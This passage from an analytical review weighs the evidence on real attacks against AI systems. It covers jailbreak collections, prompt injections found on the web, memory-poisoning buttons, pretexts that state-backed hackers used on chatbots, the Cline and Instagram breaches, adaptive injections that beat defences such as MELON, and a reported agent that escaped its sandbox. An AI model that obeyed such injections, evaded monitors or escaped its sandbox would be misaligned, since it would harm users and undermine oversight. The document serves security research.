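A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer stopped it. Facebook may also respond in different ways, for example by banning the account, asking for proof that the user is human or doing nothing for a while. Using gradients to alter an image might get it past the fourth layer, but that doesn't help a spammer whose post was stopped at the second.

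Spammers can't easily avoid the first three layers by slowing down, because each post earns little and they need to send many. Someone who patiently imitated an ordinary user might get through the activity layer. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this risk because they expect such attacks to be rare. They give no figures for what spammers have tried, so this case shows the obstacles attackers face but not the methods they choose.

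Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers and found that few dealt with systems like these. About 89 per cent of the papers considered only neural networks, and 63 per cent ran their tests on images. Only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where companies already faced attackers every day. One in five tested a real machine-learning system. Together, these papers can't show what attackers do, because few of them studied systems that attackers were trying to get past. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may still be sound on its own terms.

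### What practitioners had experienced

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system at work. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3 per cent, said yes. Their descriptions fell into four groups:

- Nine were blank or too vague to classify.
- Six were data breaches that probably had nothing to do with a model.
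- Four were ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Five were attacks on a model, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning.

Some of the five may not have been attacks. Two of the evasion reports were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent large numbers of applications to find out what an automated system preferred. One of the poisoning reports gave few details. In the other, a partner company's employees who were supposed to label training data either stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

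None of these descriptions involves gradients. The sabotage required a job with access to the data, but no technical skill. Another survey respondent described users who posted test comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then shared their findings.

These numbers are small, and the researchers recruited many respondents through personal contacts and online communities. Only 28.7 per cent of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Some of the rest may have seen an attack without recognising it, because a successful evasion attack can look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

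In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 271 practitioners reported between April and July 2023 who could access their models, inputs, outputs and training data. In 4.1 per cent of cases, outsiders had the model itself and could send it inputs, which is the access needed for a standard gradient-based evasion attack. In another 34.6 per cent, they could send inputs and see outputs but did not have the model, which is enough for an evasion attack that does not use gradients.

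Among survey respondents, 36.5 per cent allowed outsiders no queries, 15.5 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6 per cent allowed any number. Only 4.8 per cent set a limit between 100 and 1,000, although eight of the 11 query-based evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed a number in that range. They conclude that researchers often assume too much access. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. About 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, so these attacks would be practical against more systems than the 4.8 per cent with a limit in that range.

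The mismatch was clearer for poisoning. Of 16 papers in an earlier survey of poisoning attacks, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Only about 11 per cent of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, which an outsider might be able to tamper with.

The figure of 4.1 per cent may understate how often gradients could help an attacker. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) adapted a model that someone else had built. If the original is free to download, an attacker can compute gradients on it and try the resulting inputs on the company's version. This is called a transfer attack, and it works best when the two models are closely related, as they are here.

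This survey covers what attackers could have done rather than what they did. It also provides little evidence about today's assistants, because the researchers excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

### Jailbreaks that people share and use

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known collection of real jailbreaks. It contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, websites and public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from a popular type of jailbreak in which the user tells the model to play a character with no rules. The users of 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded in about 95 per cent of tests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

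These prompts took almost no effort to copy, but some had taken months of work to develop. Like the people who tested the spam filter in the 2022 survey, users shared what they learned, so most of them could benefit from skills they didn't have.

The collection can't show how often people used each prompt or why, and many may just have been curious. It also leaves out prompts that people kept private, and anyone who wanted a jailbreak to keep working had good reason not to post it.

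*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) instead examined records of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers identified about 5,700 distinct groups of jailbreak tactics in messages from users who had not been asked to break anything. The users had agreed to share their conversations, which may have discouraged people with serious criminal plans. Still, the variety of tactics is evidence that ordinary users invent many ways around a refusal by writing alone.

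### Instructions hidden in web pages

An assistant that reads the web will eventually reach a page containing a prompt injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common these pages are in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered only part of the snapshot. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

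Researchers confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. Most were copies or slight variations of one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. The most common told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also worked out what the injections were for. One injection could have more than one aim:

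| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore instructions and do another task |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
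| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Many of the people who wrote these instructions would not consider themselves attackers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6 per cent of the injections. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that a site hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in user comments and other posts. Much of this activity looks like website owners trying to keep automated visitors away from their content or waste the visitors' time. Only a few injections resembled the theft in the company assistant example.

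To test whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent when the page had been reduced to plain text, and 8 per cent for small models reading plain text. Reducing a page to plain text removed its code, and with it the signs that the instruction had been hidden from human readers.

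The injections worked less often when the models received the page's full code, partly because some pages were too long for the model to process. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and then followed its instructions. The trials used a single summarising task and no tools, so they can't show how often an assistant with email access would do something harmful.

Google did a similar search of Common Crawl for *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Its staff also began by searching for known phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI visitors away. One page was designed to lure AI systems to a second page that sent them an endless stream of text. Another contained instructions for the assistant to delete all the files on the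 user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and those it found were crude. Researchers had published effective prompts for stealing data in 2025, but attackers had not adopted them on any scale. This does not quite fit the economic argument, since the prompts were free and attackers looking for cheap methods might have been expected to copy them. Perhaps they still had too little to gain. Google suggests that earlier AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably even after an injection succeeded. It expects more numerous and sophisticated attacks as assistants become able to do more. Malicious injections had already risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not say how many there were.

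Both searches were much better at finding simple injections than unusual ones. A search for "ignore previous instructions" will miss a polite request, an instruction in German or a string of optimised gibberish. Injections like those Hofer and colleagues built would turn up only if their readable part contained one of the search phrases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limitation. The security company found attempts at fraud and access-key theft by searching for the same kind of stock phrase.

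Common Crawl also omits most social media, pages that require a login, and all private email. A website can show an injection only to AI assistants and send the archive a clean page. An attacker who wanted one company's invoices would email the company, leaving nothing on the public web for researchers to count.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data from its own monitoring of internet traffic. Khodayari and colleagues note that its cases included injections that were disguised or that changed over time, which a phrase search can easily miss. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the group documented 22 techniques for building injections. It also reported what it called the first observed case of someone using an injection to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unlike most of the website owners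 in the Common Crawl data, that advertiser was trying to defeat a security check. The group did not estimate how common such cases were across the web.

### Businesses that bias assistants

Some of the clearest evidence of people using prompt injection for profit involves ordinary companies. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses had been hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt contained in the web address. The user expects only a summary, but the prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

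Microsoft's red team used the same technique, memory poisoning, in its tests of agents. Microsoft found more than 50 different memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools were available for making them.

The method fits the economic account well. A company writes one sentence, adds it to a button and reaches every visitor who clicks, at almost no extra cost. It doesn't need to know which assistant a visitor uses or whether the instruction works on all of them. Counting prompts shows how many companies tried this, but not how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any later gave different advice.

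### What AI developers see

Unlike outside researchers, AI developers can see how people with criminal or political aims talk to their models. These users mostly want the model's help with an attack on someone else, so they have to get past its refusals. In their 2025 reports, the developers say these users tried pretexts and copied prompts.

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) examined how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini. Some copied jailbreaks from the internet and added a short request, such as an instruction to write malware. Others rephrased a refused request or sent it again. Google reported that these attempts failed and that it had seen no persistent effort to develop prompts specifically for Gemini.

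By November 2025 the group was describing more successful approaches. When Gemini refused to help one user find weaknesses in a system, the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag, a legal competition for practising hacking. Gemini then gave information the user could apply to real targets. Other users said they were students working on a university project.

OpenAI described a different approach in an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models. When the models refused direct requests for malicious software, Russian-speaking users asked instead for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble themselves. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used both approaches. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences, and they divided the operation into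 small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

NVIDIA's red team used much the same method when it presented harmful requests as authorised work. The hackers in Anthropic's report had enough skill and money to build a large automated system around Claude, so a lack of resources can't explain why they chose a cover story. That makes their choice better evidence for the red teams' position than a failed jailbreak copied from a forum.

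Each developer sees only its own service and reports only on accounts that its staff noticed and chose to write about. The reports would not include someone who got around a refusal without attracting attention. They would also leave out anyone who ran an open model on their own computer, where they could compute gradients or retrain the model to stop refusing without any company having a record of it.

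The reports are more informative about some optimised attacks than others. A suffix made with GCG usually looks like gibberish, so staff reviewing a suspicious account's conversations would probably notice it. If many of these accounts had used such suffixes, the reports would probably have mentioned them. But TAP and similar methods produce fluent English, so a prompt that a program found after hundreds of attempts on another account could look exactly like one a person typed.

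## What caused recorded breaches, and what the records miss

Recorded breaches show which attacks worked, unlike searches for hidden instructions on the web, which show only what people try. The best-documented breaches connected with AI products in 2026 began with a missing check, a software flaw, stolen credentials and, probably, a line of text that an AI agent treated as an instruction.

### A reset link for anyone who asked

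Meta gave Instagram an AI support assistant that could email password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the software didn't properly check that the email address a person gave was the one on the account, so it sent links to other addresses. Whoever received a link could set a new password and then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

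The attack took almost no skill. Krebs on Security (2026) described a Telegram video in which an attacker connected through a server near the target's home town, requested a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. The attacker told the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a code to that address. Intruders put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's account. They also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

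Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The true number is probably lower. Meta counted 37 people in Nebraska and called that an upper bound, because some of those who reset a password through the tool may have been the accounts' real owners.

Accounts differ on whether the model failed. Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate piece of code. Krebs on Security described people tricking the bot and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher, who compared it to a human support worker persuaded to grant access. Both descriptions fit the same events. But if nothing checked the address, the attackers needed little persuasion to get in, and the same gap behind an ordinary web form would have let them in too. Meta planned to fix the problem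 with a deterministic control, a working address check. The cause is therefore best described as a conventional flaw that attackers reached through a chatbot.

### The coding tool and the wrong token

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that the public files on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, explains that the agent was vulnerable because anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue, the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands.

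A title could therefore carry a prompt injection. The researcher wrote one by hand and tried it on a copy of the project, where Claude ran his code every time. From there, an intruder could tamper with stored files. The process that published Cline's nightly test version would later reuse those files, and it held the credentials for publishing. Those credentials also worked for the regular version that most people install, so an intruder who stole them could send an update to everyone.

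He reported this privately on 1 January 2026, tried again several times over the next five weeks, and got no useful answer. He published his account on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent that day. The next day an anonymous emailer told him they already had working credentials. Cline replied that it had cancelled all of them, but it had deleted the wrong token (a string of characters that software uses as a password) and left the exposed one active.

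On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later. The harm was small. Cline said that the release contained no malicious code and that the company's extensions for code editors were unaffected. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline also found no evidence that user data was exposed. The intruder could have used the same token to install a much more harmful program.

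This is about the best case on record for the red teams' position. A handwritten injection worked every time in the tests, so an attacker had nothing to gain from optimising one. The injection would also have achieved little without an agent that could run commands, a release process that trusted shared files, a token with too much power, and a botched clean-up. adnanthekhan found signs that someone had tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February, possibly with a free tool he had released himself. He called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that they had used it, so an important link in the attack remains uncertain.

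### Breaches that needed no model

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026, an advisory disclosed a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Attackers started scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later and were running exploit scripts within 21 hours, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* explains that much of this timeline comes from honeypots, decoy machines that the security company Sysdig set up to attract intruders. These decoys show how quickly attackers moved, but not how many real companies they reached.

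Attackers who want to save effort usually keep using old exploits, as the Symantec records showed. They switched quickly here, perhaps because they knew from the advisory where to look and a new exploit needed only a short script. In August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw that also let outsiders run code without an account (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV*, 2026).

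A breach at the AI company Context.ai spread to Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, without the attackers having to fool a model. Around February 2026, Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other credentials, infected Context.ai. According to the security company Trend Micro, attackers then used stolen access tokens for Google accounts to get from Context.ai into Vercel's internal systems. They exposed settings from a limited number of Vercel customers' projects. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* quotes Vercel's later warning that the compromise of Context.ai's Google app might affect hundreds of users in many organisations.

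In January 2025, outside researchers found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after the researchers reported it, but their discovery didn't show whether an intruder had already taken any data.

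Keys like these give attackers a good reason to target an AI product even if they have no interest in its model. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives the example of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different developers' models and can hold a key for each. The security company Red Canary points to s1ngularity, an attack in which tampered software packages used AI command-line tools to harvest credentials.

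### Demonstrations beside the breaches

Some of the most striking cases in the news have no known victim. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026) describes how Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 tested the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank. They sent a customer €0.02 and wrote a prompt injection in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Apart from the two cents, the attack took only the time to write a few lines. Blue41 sells protection for AI agents and has an interest in publicising the result, but the bank's assistant did have the weakness.

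The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. If an attacker planted text in a project's files, the agent could leak sensitive data once a developer opened the project and sent the agent a message.

Headlines blur the difference between building an attack and using one. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers three related methods for stealing data, together called ReLeak, and its headline refers to "hackers", a "campaign" and "victims". Anyone counting breaches from headlines would probably include this one, even if nobody had used the methods to steal data.

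| Cause | Case | Entry point | Model's part | Harm | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Instagram support assistant, 2026 | Password reset by chat | Passed on the request | Up to 20,225 people affected | Yes |
| Software flaw | Langflow, March 2026 | Server that ran code without a login | None | Intruders could control servers; victims uncounted | Yes |
| Stolen credentials | Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Malware at Context.ai | None reported | Exposed customer settings | Yes |
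| Open database | DeepSeek, 2025 | Database on the public internet | None | Exposed chats and keys | Found by researchers |
| Prompt injection and excessive permissions | Cline, 2026 | Title of an issue (probable) | Ran an intruder's commands (probable) | Unauthorised software release | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Bunq, 2026 | Description of a bank transfer | Delivered a phishing message | None in the test | Shown by researchers |
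| Prompt injection | Amazon Kiro, 2026 | Text in project files | Could leak data | None reported | Reported as a flaw |

The model had no known role in two of the four exploited cases. In the Instagram case, it relayed a request that other software should have rejected. The Cline case is the only one in which an attacker probably had to manipulate the model. The table includes these cases because someone described them in detail, so the proportions may not hold for breaches in general.

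### What the aggregate figures count

Larger numbers come from a survey that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM each year. More than 20 per cent of the 602 organisations in the 2026 edition reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). (The "one in four" in the title refers to breaches in which the attackers used AI, whatever they attacked, mostly for faked voices or faces and for malware.) Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, so the survey can't show what share of all companies had an AI product breached.

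The two most common causes, at 27 per cent each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and wrongly configured cloud services. These figures appear to support the red teams directly, though they rest on a small number of organisations. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that 21 per cent of organisations had an AI incident, which is about 126 of the 602. If IBM's percentages refer to that group, each cause accounts for about 34 organisations. Together the two causes account for at most 54 per cent, because some organisations may have named both.

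The categories also describe which part failed, but not how the attacker made it fail. Someone might compromise a plug-in with a stolen password, or with a prompt injection that made the model misuse it. A breach that IBM's figures attribute to a weakness outside the model may therefore still have involved an attack on the model.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI-related breach, or about 116 of 126, lacked proper access controls for AI. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how common the controls were among the other organisations. Only 40 per cent of the 602 organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 241 had them and 361 did not. The rate of AI breaches was therefore about 32 per cent (116 of 361) among organisations without the controls and 4 per cent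 (10 of 241) among those with them.

If "access controls" meant the same thing in both survey questions, that would be an eightfold difference. Some of it may be hindsight, since an organisation that has just had a breach is more likely to judge its controls improper. Organisations with good controls may also be better at everything else. But these two effects probably don't explain all of a gap this large.

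In the same survey, the most expensive kinds of AI incident were successful attacks on models. Model inversion (extracting training data) cost an average of $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A company that ranks threats by likelihood times damage might therefore rank prompt injection higher than its frequency alone would suggest. However, a few very large losses could have raised these averages, and IBM does not give the number of incidents behind them.

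IBM also found similar incident rates whether organisations used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor. If gradient-based attacks were a major cause of breaches, products built on open models might be breached more often, because attackers can download the weights. The similar rates suggest that these attacks are not a major cause, but the evidence is weak because organisations that run open models differ from the others in many ways.

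CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which includes both Langflow flaws, has a stricter standard of proof, because the agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers are using it. But the catalogue counts flaws, not victims, and covers only flaws with a number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a chatbot's refusals, seldom have one. So although the catalogue is excellent evidence that attackers exploit ordinary flaws in AI software, it is almost useless for comparing those flaws with jailbreaks.

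Honeypots, or decoy systems, catch some attempts that never reach a catalogue. Over 90 days, Wiz saw attackers run code on exposed servers that connect models to tools, send blind prompt injections whose results they couldn't see directly, and use software written specifically for AI systems they had already broken into. But decoys mostly attract people scanning the internet for easy targets, and someone preparing an attack on one company's model would have no reason to visit them.

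### Looking for a computed attack

Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks that an algorithm had constructed. They started with ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases that lacked a detailed account or relied only on human effort, and added well-known papers that presented their attacks as practical. This gave them eight cases. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academia, against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and with malicious intent.

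Few of the eight met that standard. Academics had copied a translation model, fooled a face recogniser with a printed sticker on a hat, and played a sound that made a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker. In three other cases, outsiders reported the weakness to the company. These included the Cylance antivirus product described earlier and a facial-recognition service that had left its code and training data where anyone could get them. Attackers could have used the code and data to build precise attacks on the model, but they would have got both through a badly configured web service.

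The remaining report described an attack on Proofpoint's spam filter, and this attack came closest to those in the academic literature. The product put information about its judgements into emails. Researchers used this information to build a copy of the filter, found inputs that fooled the copy, and used them on the real one. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because the product had other layers of detection that the attack didn't affect.

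That leaves two cases, and only one was a clear crime. In China, fraudsters stole people's photographs and used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a face, to pass a government tax office's facial-recognition check. They then sent false invoices and obtained $77 million. They used machine learning to impersonate people the system was supposed to accept. Nothing in the account suggests that they used the recogniser's gradients to compute how to change an image. In the other case, Google accused Microsoft's Bing in 2011 of copying its search results. Neither the alleged copying nor its detection required machine learning.

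Neither this review nor the table includes a confirmed malicious attack that used gradients against its target. Raff and colleagues think the "lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild" is probably due to the difficulty of full-knowledge attacks. It could also be that such attacks happen now and then but nobody recognises them.

### How a breach drops out of the record

Companies can miss even crude attacks. The Maine register dates the Instagram breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Word of the method began spreading on Telegram the day the breach was discovered, and Meta might have taken longer to notice if the people who knew about it had kept quiet. *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*, Digital Watch's account of IBM's 2025 survey, reports that 8 per cent of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised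 their AI systems.

That uncertainty also affects the apparent trend. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) gives a figure of 13 per cent, which rose to 21 per cent in 2026. That eight-point rise is about as large as the group that didn't know. Attacks on AI products probably became more common as more companies adopted these products, but better detection alone could produce an increase of this size.

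An experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company, suggests that AI services lose more data than their customers hear about. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes how Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Third parties visited the addresses and tried credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had compromised some providers and that some companies reselling access to models had read prompts without permission. Ordinary customers would not have found out, because their secrets don't send an alert when someone uses them.

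When a company does notice a breach, it may get the cause wrong. WorkOS, which makes software for developers, disclosed in November 2026 that someone had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. Four days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), it gave a new explanation after a security researcher came forward. He said an AI agent he was evaluating had escaped its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS by accident. This was not a breach of an AI product, but it shows that an explanation can depend on the person responsible coming forward, which a criminal would not have done.

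The same breach can also be recorded under different causes in different lists. The AI Incident Database attributes the Cline breach to prompt injection and tampering with stored files. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the software advisory for the same event, starts with a compromised publishing token, so someone counting causes from advisories would file it under stolen credentials. If adnanthekhan had not published his research, the public might have heard only about the stolen token. Maine's register describes the Instagram breach only as "Other".

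Many attacks would never lead to a public notice, because notification laws mainly cover personal data. A company has to tell the authorities about hijacked accounts, but usually not about a spam filter that let through a thousand messages. Evasion, the kind of attack in which researchers have used gradients the most, often causes this sort of failure, which may appear in the company's own figures only as a slightly higher error rate.

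Finally, investigators who have the malicious input can rarely tell how the attacker made it. This is true of the phishers' blurred logos, fluent prompts like those TAP generates, and the title of a GitHub issue.

### How many attacks could have gone unrecorded

A short calculation shows how much depends on the chance of recognising an attack. The figures are invented. Suppose N gradient-based attacks on AI products took place over some period, and each had a probability q of ending up on the record as a gradient-based attack. If the cases are independent, the chance that none did is

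(1 − q)ᴺ

If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of being recorded (q = 0.5), the chance that none is recorded is 6.25 per cent for four attacks and 3.1 per cent for five. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, an empty record therefore rules out five or more attacks, but not four. If q is 0.05, there could have been as many as 58 attacks at the same confidence level.

| Chance of identifying each attack | Most attacks compatible with none on record |
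|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

A 5 per cent chance is not especially pessimistic, because the victim has to notice the attack, trace it to an input, work out how the attacker made that input, and publish the result. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05. The 58 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the record would also be empty if no attacks had occurred.

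The assumption of independence could fail in either direction. If one attacker sent the same optimised input to 50 companies, a single good investigation might expose all 50 attacks. A skilled group that always covered its tracks would have a q close to zero, so an empty record would put no useful limit on how many attacks it had carried out.

Showing that simple attacks cause most breaches requires comparing how many simple and gradient-based breaches occurred, including unrecorded ones. Suppose 200 breaches began with handcrafted prompts or conventional flaws, and half of them were recorded. If there were also 58 unrecorded gradient-based attacks, these would make up 22 per cent of the total, and simple attacks would still be a clear majority. But if each gradient-based attack had a 1 per cent chance of being recorded, as many as 298 could have gone unrecorded, which would be 60 per cent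 of the total. A short record also weakens the claim. If there were 20 simple breaches, ten of them recorded, 58 unrecorded gradient-based attacks would outnumber the 20 by almost three to one.

We can't conclude from the records alone that attackers never compute gradients, or reliably estimate what percentage of breaches simple attacks cause. It is reasonable to think they cause most breaches, but that judgement also relies on the argument that attacks are likely to be rare if they are expensive. Someone who thought optimised attacks were cheap and almost impossible to recognise could disagree based on the same records.

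Conclusions about the known breaches are much safer. Attackers took over Instagram accounts because software didn't check an address, and broke into Langflow servers because the servers ran strangers' code. Fixing those flaws would have prevented these breaches, however many others went unrecorded. A program may have written the text that started the Cline breach, but the attacker didn't need one. The Cline case is still a reason not to ignore the model, because the attacker probably got in through an instruction that Claude should not have followed.

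## Optimised and handcrafted attacks on the same targets

Simple attacks might account for most recorded breaches because they work better than optimised ones, or only because they cost less and need less access. Breach records can't separate these explanations, so researchers need to test both kinds of attack on the same target. Few have done so, and their results depend heavily on how many attempts each kind of attack gets and who judges success.

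In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how easily comparisons between attacks can mislead. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models. Putting requests into low-resource languages succeeded 96 per cent of the time when a program judged the answers by matching keywords, but only 2.7 per cent when a language model judged them. Two other methods swapped ranks when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. In a separate experiment, they sent each plain request 100 times, unchanged, and the language model judged that half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. An optimised attack that uses hundreds of queries therefore has to do better than repeating the plain request.

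### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* provides the broadest comparison. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: GCG, reinforcement learning, a search guided by language models, and human testers. For each of the 12 defences, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed, so they didn't test any defence against all four. They used both the search and human testers on eight defences, and reinforcement learning on four. They tried GCG on only one of the 12.

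That defence, RPO, adds optimised text to the prompt so that the model refuses harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, GCG succeeded 96 per cent of the time and reinforcement learning 98 per cent. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and tries again, up to five times. The program runs 32 of these sessions for each request and adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well.

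Gradients were unnecessary here, but the method that used them also succeeded nearly every time, and a gap of two points on one defence is weak evidence of which method is better in general. The second method also needed more than an ordinary user's access, because its score included the probability the target model assigned to the forbidden text, a figure many commercial services don't reveal.

The search needed less access. One language model rewrote an injection, another rated the result from 1 to 10, and the program built on promising versions for up to 800 queries. It could see the target's output and, where there was a filter, the filter's score. Nasr and colleagues ran it on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants with tools such as email. They compared it with a fixed injection that comes with the benchmark and that anyone could copy:

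| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special tokens, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard is a filter trained to recognise injections. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request, and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions.

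The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on most tasks, often quickly, but a tester who only copied the fixed injection would have concluded that the model was immune, with or without a defence. When the search succeeded against the undefended models, it typically needed 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, few enough for a patient person to send by hand, and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

The successful injections also read as if a person had written them. Many were dull office notes that required the assistant to complete an administrative step before answering the user. Nasr and colleagues noticed only strategies that people had already published. The search worked well because it made repeated attempts and adapted a familiar trick to each task.

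Knowing how the defence worked also helped. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without a description of MELON and in 95 per cent with one. With the description, the search produced injections that told the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising, which is the task in MELON's second run.

### What the human contest adds

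More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the same kinds of assistant. They typed injections into a web page, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as they happened, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

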